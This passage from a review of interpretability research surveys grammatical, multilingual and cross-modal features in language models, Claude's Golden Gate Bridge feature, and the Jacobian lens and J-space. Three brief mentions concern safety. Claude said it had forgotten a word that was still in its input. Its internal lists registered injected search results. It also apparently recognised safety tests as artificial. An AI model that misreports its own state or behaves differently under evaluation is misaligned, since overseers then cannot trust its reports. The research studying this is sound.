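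When the researchers removed every feature shared by at least two languages from Llama 3, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. The researchers had chosen the features for their effect on these same probes, and measured only the probes' accuracy. The result therefore shows that the probes rely mostly on shared features, but not that Llama 3 does when it writes. Summing over the sentence also means that a probe can detect that a sentence contains a plural noun without identifying which word is plural or what role that word has.

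Steering provides better evidence. Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama 3 translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one feature at a multiple of its highest observed value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, as judged by the probes, and rarely affected the other concepts. But for some concepts, one feature was often not enough. The researchers also had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a probe had no comparable effect on what the model wrote.

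### From a plural subject to a plural verb

Subject-verb agreement is a more direct test of whether a model uses a feature, because the result appears in the model's next-token probabilities. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured the model's preference for singular or plural verbs over 367 pairs of verb forms, since a single pair such as "has" and "have" could also reflect a change of tense. In pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, they copied the value of one feature from one prompt into the other. An effect of 1 means that copying the feature changed the preference as much as changing the subject itself would.

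The table shows the most influential plural feature in each of three models. The number before the slash is the effect of giving a plural noun the feature's singular value, and the number after it is the effect of doing the reverse. In the last row, the verb has to agree with "dog".

| Prompt | Pythia-70m | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man in the park … | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
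| The man that the dog sees … | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
| The man that the dog … | 0.74 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

A single feature thus accounts for a large part of the choice of verb, especially when the verb directly follows its subject. Almost all of Solinsky and Pakhomov's features mark the plural, and they found only one in these three models' embeddings that marks the singular. They conclude that the models treat singular as the default and add a mark for plural. In Pythia-70m, the mark works mainly by suppressing a feature that selects singular verbs.

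The features in the table come from dictionaries trained on the embeddings, so they depend only on the token. They group words by form, but they cannot distinguish the singular "deer" in "one deer" from the plural in "two deer". Some also group words partly by meaning. In Pythia-70m, one plural feature is most active on words for people and occupations, another mostly on objects such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words related to art, learning and religion.

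Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a similar pattern for grammatical number without using a sparse autoencoder. They studied Pythia-1b on prompts such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and reduced the main route between subject and verb to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They are highly active on plural nouns but about equally inactive on singular nouns and words that are not nouns, which fits the idea that singular is the default. The attention head carries the number to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons push the model towards or away from the correct verb form.

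Yao and colleagues used two interventions to measure how much the agreement depends on this circuit. Normally, the log-ratio of the correct verb's probability to the wrong verb's averages 3.48, so the correct verb is about 32 times as likely. When they replaced the circuit's activations with their average values, the log-ratio fell to 0.76, which makes the correct verb only about twice as likely. The circuit is thus (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78% necessary by their measure. When they instead used the activations from the prompt with the other grammatical number, the log-ratio fell to −2.29, which makes the wrong verb about ten times as likely. A complete reversal would have brought it to −3.48, so the circuit is (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83% sufficient.

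Within the attention head, one direction out of 256 dimensions carried essentially the whole effect. The circuit worked on natural sentences from Wikipedia, where it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient, but it failed on prompts with an added adverb. Yao and colleagues selected the neurons partly by hand and do not claim to have found the complete mechanism. For example, a second head also carries some of the number signal.

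### Sentences with a missing object

"I know who the man liked" is complete even though nothing follows "liked", because "who" stands for the missing object. "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Linguists call "who" the filler and the place of the missing object the gap. Fillers and gaps also occur in constructions that look quite different, such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

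Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether Pythia models handle seven of these constructions in the same way. They used a method called distributed alignment search, which learns a direction a of length 1. If b is the model's vector for a sentence without a filler and s is the vector at the same position in a sentence with one, the method replaces b with

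b + (s·a − b·a)a

The new vector is b with its component along a replaced by that of s. Training adjusts a until this replacement makes the model treat the sentence as if it had a filler, for example by ending "I know that the man liked" with a full stop.

Like a probe, the direction could succeed just by fitting its training examples, so Boguraev and colleagues tested it on constructions left out of the training and on two controls without fillers. One was subject-verb agreement. The other compared verbs that take an object, such as "liked", with verbs that don't, such as "ran", to check whether the direction only made a full stop more likely. In sentences with one clause, the direction had a significantly larger effect on the left-out constructions than on either control at every position.

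The models therefore seem to share a mechanism across constructions, but it does not depend on grammar alone. The effect was stronger when the fillers in training and testing were both animate ("who") or both inanimate ("what"), although linguists do not expect animacy to change the structure. The mechanism also did not seem to carry over from one clause to another.

### Readable, steerable and used

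Steering a feature can change a model's output even if the model does not normally use the feature for that purpose. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70m that consistently made the model produce plural verbs when they forced it on at the end of prompts such as "The men that the dog sees". But without steering, the feature tracked whether "dog" was singular or plural, not "men", so it could not have made the next verb agree with "men". They now also check that a feature's normal values differ between contexts where it should be active and contexts where it should not.

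By this stricter standard, the evidence that a model uses its grammatical features is strongest for number. These features differ between singular and plural subjects in normal operation, and changing them changes the verb. For gender and tense, the steering experiments show that a feature can influence a translation, but the ablations tested only probes. For complete parse trees, the structural probe shows only that the distances can be read from the model's activations.

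## Concepts that survive a change of wording, language or medium

To test whether a feature tracks meaning rather than grammar or particular words, researchers express the same meaning in different words, another language or a picture, and check whether the same feature is active. Translation is especially useful because an English sentence and its Chinese version share almost no tokens, so a feature that is active on both can't be detecting one particular token. But it could be detecting any of a list of words, such as "bridge", "pont" and "мост". Researchers therefore also need the reverse test, in which they keep the words but change the meaning, and a feature that tracks the original meaning should stop being active.

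### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known examples come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Sparse autoencoders had worked on small models by then, but nobody knew whether they would work on a large one. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream halfway through the model because they expected to find abstract features there. On average, fewer than 300 features are active on a token, and together they account for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder are "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

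One feature is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly active on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in brackets. This feature had the highest average activation in the dictionary for each language. All these sentences name the bridge, so a feature that detected its name in many languages would give the same result.

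The feature's response to pictures is better evidence. It is active on images of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Some features respond to almost any image, so the researchers excluded those that were also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the most active on the bridge images.

When the model reads the bridge's name, several features at different levels are active at once. On the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five features are the bridge feature, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for words in phrases with "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself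 as the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Errors in code and inner conflict

Code allows a stricter test, because it is usually clear whether a program contains an error. One feature in the smallest dictionary is active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme. It is also active on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, where nothing is misspelled, but not on misspellings in English prose. Wording may still contribute, since some of the examples that activate the feature most strongly contain names such as "thisFunctionCrashes".

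Templeton and colleagues then steered the model with this feature in three ways:

- They gave the model correct code and set the feature to a high value. The model produced an error message.
- They gave it faulty code and set the feature to a large negative value. The model predicted the output that the code would have had without the fault.
- They repeated the second test with a marker at the end that indicates a new line of code. The model rewrote the code without the fault, though this result depended on details of the prompt.

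The code error feature probably doesn't cover every kind of error. It was the only concrete example the researchers had found of an abstract code feature that spans many programming languages. Features for basic code syntax carried over from Python to Java, a closely related language, but not to the more distant Haskell.

Another feature responds differently to the same word when its meaning changes. It is active on the function name "bar" when "bar" is defined to add numbers, but not when it is defined to multiply them. It is also active when "bar" only calls another function that adds. The name is the same each time, so the feature must depend on what the function does.

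Some features represent more general ideas, such as one that is active on descriptions of inner conflict, like a person torn between two options. The features with the closest directions concern trade-offs, opposing principles, legal conflicts, reluctance and guilt. Templeton and colleagues found the conflict feature active when they asked the model to forget a word. A transformer cannot delete a word from its input, but the model answered that it had forgotten the word. When they held this feature at twice its highest observed value, the model revealed the word and answered that it could not forget. A feature for openness and honesty also led to an accurate answer, so the effect is not specific to the idea of conflict.

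A feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, is active on discussions of backdoors in code and also on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. The researchers chose the images by hand, so these examples show that the feature can respond to such images, but not how consistently it does.

### What the dictionaries miss

Templeton and colleagues had the language model Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, including the one for the bridge, for how well they matched the feature's description. Strong activations consistently matched. But the researchers had chosen these features because they were easy to interpret, and they could not rigorously measure how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present.

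The dictionaries are also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model may still represent such a concept by combining features. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

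The steering experiments usually had to set features to values beyond any they had in the text data, so, as with the grammatical features, the results may not show what the features normally do. Templeton and colleagues also warn against concluding that a model is deceptive because it has features for deception, since a model needs to represent lies to read about them.

### "The opposite of small" in three languages

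A feature can be active in several languages without contributing to the model's answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore traces how features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward parts, with 30 million features spread over all layers. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a map of which features influence which others as the model produces its answer. The graph describes an approximation of the model, so they tested the graph by changing features in the model itself.

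They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token had to be the answer. The computation goes as follows:

1. At the word for "small", early features represent smallness.
2. At the final quotation mark, features in the first few layers identify the language of the text.
3. In the middle layers at the same position, features for opposites become active. They change what the attention heads attend to, and features for largeness become active as a result.
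4. The features for largeness and for the language together activate an output feature, such as "big" in Chinese, which promotes the right word.

The features for smallness, opposites and largeness are mostly shared across languages. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 are active in all three prompts. The features that identify the language and those that produce the final word are specific to each language. Lindsey and colleagues tested this division by replacing one group of features at a time.

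| Features removed | Features put in their place | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| opposite | synonym, from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| smallness | heat, from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| language of the prompt | another language | the opposite of "small" in that other language |

In the first two experiments, features taken from English text worked in French and Chinese, so the shared features do influence the answer. But the intervention had to be strong. In the synonym swap, the answer changed in each language at about four times the features' normal activation, and the researchers used six times. The circuits also differ more than the count of 20 suggests, because only 10 of the 27 features are important enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The graph also cannot show the crucial step in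 which the features for opposites redirect attention. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

To find out how general the sharing is, they had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. They then calculated

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in at least one version

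If 100 features were active on the English paragraph, 80 on its French translation and 60 on both, the overlap would be 60/(100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. The baseline was the same measure for unrelated paragraphs in the two languages. It does not account for the names and numbers that translations share but unrelated paragraphs do not. Features in the first and last layers were mostly language-specific, while those in the middle layers were shared much more.

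Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Haiku's proportion of shared features was more than twice the smaller model's. Two models are too few to establish how sharing depends on size.

### Separating the word from its language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (*Separating Tongue from Thought*, 2024) had earlier separated concept from language using activation patching, which needs no dictionary of features. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five translated words followed by a sixth to translate. For example, the model might have to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in the source prompt, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the target prompt. They copied the vector at the last token of the source prompt into the same layer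 of the target run. The table shows which answer this made most likely, based on 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer at which the vector was copied | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Up to layer 11, the copied vector makes no difference, because later layers still take both the word and the language from the target prompt. From layer 12, the vector determines the output language, and a few layers later it also determines the word, so the model computes the language before the word.

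This order is compatible with two explanations. Either the model represents the concept separately from the language, or it has one representation for "book in German", another for "book in Russian", and so on. Dumas and colleagues distinguished them by averaging. If the vector for a concept is the sum of a concept part c and a language part, then the average over k input languages is

c + (language part 1 + … + language part k)/k

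and the concept part remains intact. If the two cannot be separated, the average should be a confusing mixture. The researchers averaged the vectors for a word such as "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put the result in place of "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model gave the Chinese for "book" with a *higher* probability than when they used a vector from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit came from mixing languages. They suggest that it works like a majority vote, with errors from individual languages cancelling out. The result held in five other models, including Llama 2 70B.

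Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, most of which have an everyday word in every language. Words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, might well behave differently.

### A hub for languages, sums, code and images

The same idea may apply beyond languages. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models convert different kinds of input into one shared space, process them there and convert the result back. The name comes from a theory that a central hub in the human brain connects regions for sight, hearing and other senses.

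They first compared whole activation vectors. For 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, the vectors for translations were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. Vectors for sums such as "5+3" were also more similar to those for English phrases with the same value, such as "two plus six", than to those for phrases with other values.

Similar vectors may reflect only shared words, so Wu and colleagues added a control. They paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation for who did what to whom, then swapped the two names in the notation. The swap kept the same words but changed the meaning, and the similarity fell. BLOOM, one of the older models they tested, did little better than chance on this control, although its vectors for translated sentences were similar. Similarity between translations is therefore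 weak evidence that a model represents the exact meaning of a sentence.

For images, they used models that process pictures and text together. The vectors for 1,000 images were closer to the vectors for their own captions than to those for other captions, and the same was true of 1,000 sound clips and their labels. In a simpler test, they showed a model called LLaVA images of a single colour and looked for the vocabulary token closest to the vector for each part of the image. The closest token was the colour's name only just over 20% of the time at best.

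They also tested whether the shared space affects the output by using vectors for English words to steer the model in arithmetic and code. In sums such as "4=1+3", they added the difference between the vectors for "two" and "three", taken from English phrases, just before the last number. At some strengths, in 90% of cases or more, the model wrote the smaller number and then added another to keep the sum correct, as in "4=1+2+1". In Python code, adding the vector for "start" and subtracting the one for "end" changed up to 67% of 159 calls of the form range(end) to range(0, end), a longer form with the same meaning.

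### Eyes in prose, ASCII art and drawings

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that individual features also carry over between formats. The researchers used faces in ASCII art, made of keyboard characters, and in SVG, which describes a drawing in code as circles, lines and other shapes. They removed any comments that revealed what the pictures showed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature active on descriptions of eyes in several languages was also active on the eyes of both faces.

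The feature depends on the surrounding drawing. An "@" activates it when placed below characters that outline the top of a head, but not on its own. In SVG, a small circle activates it only after a larger circle for the face. When the researchers put the code for the eyes before the code for the rest of the face, the activation disappeared, because the model had not yet read anything that would identify them as eyes. The features can also activate on the wrong part of a drawing. The feature for mouths was active on a dog's red collar once the lines for the actual mouth were elsewhere in the code.

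Steering also worked across formats. The researchers gave a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had not yet been trained as an assistant the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar picture. Steering negatively with a feature that promotes the word "smile" produced a frown, and steering about half as strongly produced a straight mouth. Steering with the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Anthropic calls these experiments preliminary, and most of them involve concrete things such as eyes and cats rather than abstract ideas.

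ASCII art and SVG are still text. With photographs, a model can reach the same concept through different components. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compared the components that vision-language models use for matching tasks in images and in text, and found them largely different. The parts that process the question and produce the answer could be swapped between the two with little loss in performance, but the parts that process the image or text itself could not. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which the model gradually combines visual and semantic concepts.

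### Does the shared space lean towards English?

A space shared between languages may still be closer to one of them. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models select the important words in a space close to English and then translate them. Much of their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the matrix that normally produces next-token scores to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

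When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English before the French words appeared. Grammatical words such as "le" did not appear in English first. Schut and colleagues then had four models write 720 sentences each and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the lens. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya, the most multilingual of the four, had the lowest share, but the amount of multilingual training does not explain the difference between Mixtral and Llama.

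The lens is itself biased because it can only express a vector in terms of output tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for largeness often have a stronger direct connection to "large" or "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. The lens would then show English even if the features themselves were neutral. They conclude that the features are genuinely multilingual but that English is the default output.

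The preference also depends on the training data. In Llama 3, Wu and colleagues found the same pattern as Schut and colleagues. The English translation of the next Chinese word scored higher than the Chinese word itself from layer 17 until almost the last layer. But in Baichuan 2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the input was English. BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed no clear preference.

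Steering results are harder to reconcile with a language-neutral space. Schut and colleagues computed directions for 72 target words from sentences in five languages and used them to make models write about those topics. Directions from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Wu and colleagues steered Llama 3 towards positive or negative sentiment in Spanish and Chinese, and found that steering with English worked about as well as steering with the language of the text. The tasks differ, because a sentence can become more positive in many ways, whereas Schut and colleagues required a particular word to appear.

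*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) takes a third position, that models work internally in whatever language they receive. GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. This result is evidence against English always being the best language for getting an answer, but it is weak evidence about internal features, because a model could share its concepts across languages and still retrieve some facts more easily from their original wording.

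Schut and colleagues' own results also support a shared representation of facts. They blended the English and Dutch vectors for "the capital of Canada" in varying proportions. This mainly changed the language of the answer and left its accuracy about the same, although the models tended towards English. The result fits a representation with a common part for Ottawa and a separate part for the language, much like the one Dumas and colleagues found for single words.

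## Intermediate judgements and relations that the text never states

A person completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" would probably think of a spider first and then of its eight legs, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A language model might take the same intermediate step, or it might have learned to associate webs and legs directly with the number 8. Models may also form judgements that the text doesn't state, for example that a piece of code has a bug or that a search result is fake. Translation and paraphrase don't help much in finding such representations, because the prompt contains no word for the concept.

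Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for unstated intermediate judgements and relations in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked out which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats an activation from an earlier layer as if it came from the last one. This works fairly well near the end of the model but breaks down further back. The Jacobian lens first converts the activation into the form that it typically takes by the end. There are four steps:

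1. Take the vector h at position t in the layer under study. A small change to h also changes the final vector z at that position and at every later one. For very small changes the relationship is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes it.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix for each layer:

   J = average of ∂z(t′)/∂h(t), with t′ at or after t

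3. To read an activation, multiply it by J. Then apply the rescaling (norm) and the matrix U that the model itself uses to compute next-token scores:

   scores = U norm(Jh)

4. Sort the vocabulary by score and read off the tokens at the top.

If J left every vector unchanged, step 3 would be the logit lens. For example, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and U scores "spider" by the first number and "the" by the second. An activation in a middle layer is (1, 3), and the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers. If we ignore rescaling, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 and "the" a score of 3. The Jacobian lens swaps the numbers first, so "spider" gets 3 and "the" gets 1. The direction for "spider" in this layer is therefore (0, 1). Gurnee and colleagues call such a direction a J-lens vector, and every token has one in each layer.

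The averaging separates a concept from its use in a particular prompt. In the question about webs, a stronger representation of a spider should make "8" more likely, while in other texts it would promote other words. Over many texts, these prompt-specific effects should largely cancel out, leaving the tendency to say "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues compared their method, the Jacobian lens, with the logit lens and with the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. They number layers by depth, from 0 to 100. On one prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens produced meaningless fragments before layer 58, and the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, skipping the intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens also found more of the expected intermediate concepts on all six sets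 of prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is consistent with its purpose of finding intermediate concepts.

### What the lists contain

For the question about webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 processed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate results appeared in the order a person would compute them. The sum, 21, reached the top of the list around layer 71, and 42 followed about eight layers later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

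Other lists contain judgements about the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, for which the list contained "ERROR". This is similar to the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. For the raw letters of a protein sequence, the list included the protein's biological function, and for fabricated search results it included "fake" and "injection". In safety tests, some lists contained words for fiction or testing, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as artificial.

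A concept can also appear among the top tokens at intermediate layers while the model writes about something else. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top token in a range of layers was "orange". When they asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. In both cases, the top token in the final layers was the continuation of "crookedly", and Claude output only the copied sentence.

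### Swapping one concept for another

A word on the list might be a by-product that plays no part in the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged two concepts inside the model. Let v₁ and v₂ be the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and let a and b be the amounts of each in the activation h. They replaced h with

h + (b − a)v₁ + (a − b)v₂

If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", swapping the two concepts removes 2.8 units of "spider", adds 2.8 of "ant" and leaves everything else unchanged. Doing this at every position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

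The vector for "spider" might itself contain some of the answer "8", in which case swapping it would bypass the second step of the reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept worked a median of about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer.

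This check did not give the same result in another model. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, built a Jacobian lens for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior researchers. On their questions, swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. His group confirmed some other results, including those on translation, but failed to reproduce the ones on arithmetic and poetry, possibly because of mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. Nanda is still convinced that models store intermediate results in this way, but the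 evidence for unstated steps in factual questions comes mainly from Anthropic's research on its own Claude models.

Nanda found an experiment on decision-making especially convincing. In it, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended with A, told it whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching. At the full stop before its answer, the list contained words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping these contents reversed the model's choice in both cases. The prompt mentions both strategies but doesn't state which one to follow, so the representation reflects a judgement about the situation.

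To test whether different computations use the same representation, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed the answers to "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Across 16 such relations, which also covered months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, which were only weakly present in the lens. Either the model handles small numbers differently, or its representation of a number doesn't match the vector for the corresponding token.

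### The J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so almost any activation can be written as some combination of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many vectors can be combined. They define a layer's J-space as the set of all sums of at most k J-lens vectors, each multiplied by a non-negative number, and usually set k to 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder lies outside the J-space. The J-lens vectors resemble a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, except that each vector already has a token as its label.

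The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what an equal number of random directions would explain. But a test on 90 two-step questions showed that it has a large effect on reasoning. For each unstated concept, the researchers averaged the activations from other prompts that implied it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. This gave them a direction for each concept without using the lens. They then split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder.

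| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the averaged direction | 61% |
| Remainder of the averaged direction | 28% |
| The same remainder, with the concept's J-space component held at its normal value | 6% |

The J-space component made up only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it worked as well as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves. The rest of the direction lost most of its effect when the researchers prevented it from changing the J-space. The J-space may have this influence because the next feed-forward layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

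The J-space also partly separates features by level. Only a small fraction of the features in the researchers' sparse autoencoders have directions that align with it. Most of the others are low-level features, such as those for syntax.

### What depends on the J-space

A concept can be in the J-space without affecting what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude several tasks involving Spanish passages, and "Spanish" was in the J-space in all of them. When they swapped it for "French", Claude identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted.

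A model can also use an intermediate quantity that does not appear in the J-space. To break lines at the right width, it has to track how many characters it has written, but no numbers appeared in the J-space while Claude was just continuing a text. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there and Claude answered "46". Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but not where Claude broke lines. Claude seems to represent the count in one form for breaking lines and in another for answering questions.

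To find out what the model can do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the tokens the model was most likely to write next, so that the removal would not simply block its answer. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given passage barely changed. Performance in mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

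On ordinary text, the ablation usually made little difference to the next token. When it did, the right word often depended on something the passage only implied, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species' name. In these cases, the model still wrote a plausible but more generic continuation.

It is less clear what the affected tasks have in common. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, yet in the full study, performance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell well below Haiku's. Performance on multiple-choice questions may hold up because the correct answer is in the prompt. The ablation spares likely *next* tokens, but J-lens vectors promote later words too, so it may also disrupt long answers by removing words the model would need a sentence later. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict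 which tasks will need the J-space.

### How much fits, and in which layers

About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, but they do not represent 25 separate ideas, because related words together seem to stand for their category. After the word "shark", the active vectors already included those for "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When Claude read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category was present after the first few words, including words it had not yet reached. As soon as a list changed from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared. When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were present at any one time, and only one or two in any layer.

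The J-space has this kind of content only from about layer 38 to layer 92. In earlier layers, the lists are mostly noise, and in later layers they show the next token. Because these measurements depend on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a change at layer 38 without using the lens. They ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other, as if the model had settled on one interpretation.

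The abrupt switch matters for Gurnee and colleagues' comparison with the brain. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists largely of specialised processors that work separately. People can report a piece of information, or reason with it, only when a shared workspace makes it available to all these processors. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role, though they do not claim that a model has the brain's full architecture or any subjective experience.

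Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but have four reservations:

- **Entry.** In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly and completely or not at all, which they call ignition. They consider this not yet fully demonstrated in Claude, though the experiment with mixed countries, added after their first draft, points that way.
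- **Capacity.** Twenty-five concepts would be far more than the three or four that people can usually hold in working memory. They accept that the true number of separate ideas is smaller.
- **Location.** The theory predicts specialised neurons for the workspace, whereas the J-space shares its neurons with everything else in the model.
- **Feedback.** Loops between brain regions keep the workspace active. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers, although later layers can build on earlier ones and the model can read what it has already written.

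These reservations concern the parallel with the brain. They don't affect the evidence that Claude represents unstated concepts and uses them.

### Relations and rules

The Jacobian lens cannot show how concepts relate. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that eight is the number of legs. To study a relation, one has to hold it fixed and change everything it connects. Zhang, Shen and colleagues did this in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), using short sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share no tokens but follow the same pattern.

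They recorded the vectors at the last token of each sequence. For each vocabulary, they measured how similar the vectors for different sequences were, then checked whether these similarities matched across the two vocabularies. In Qwen3-8B, the match was closest in the middle layers. They also trained a probe on one vocabulary to recognise the rule from what each layer adds to the residual stream, and tested it on the other vocabulary. This probe was also most accurate in the middle layers, where a second probe was less accurate at identifying the token itself. They saw the same general pattern in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

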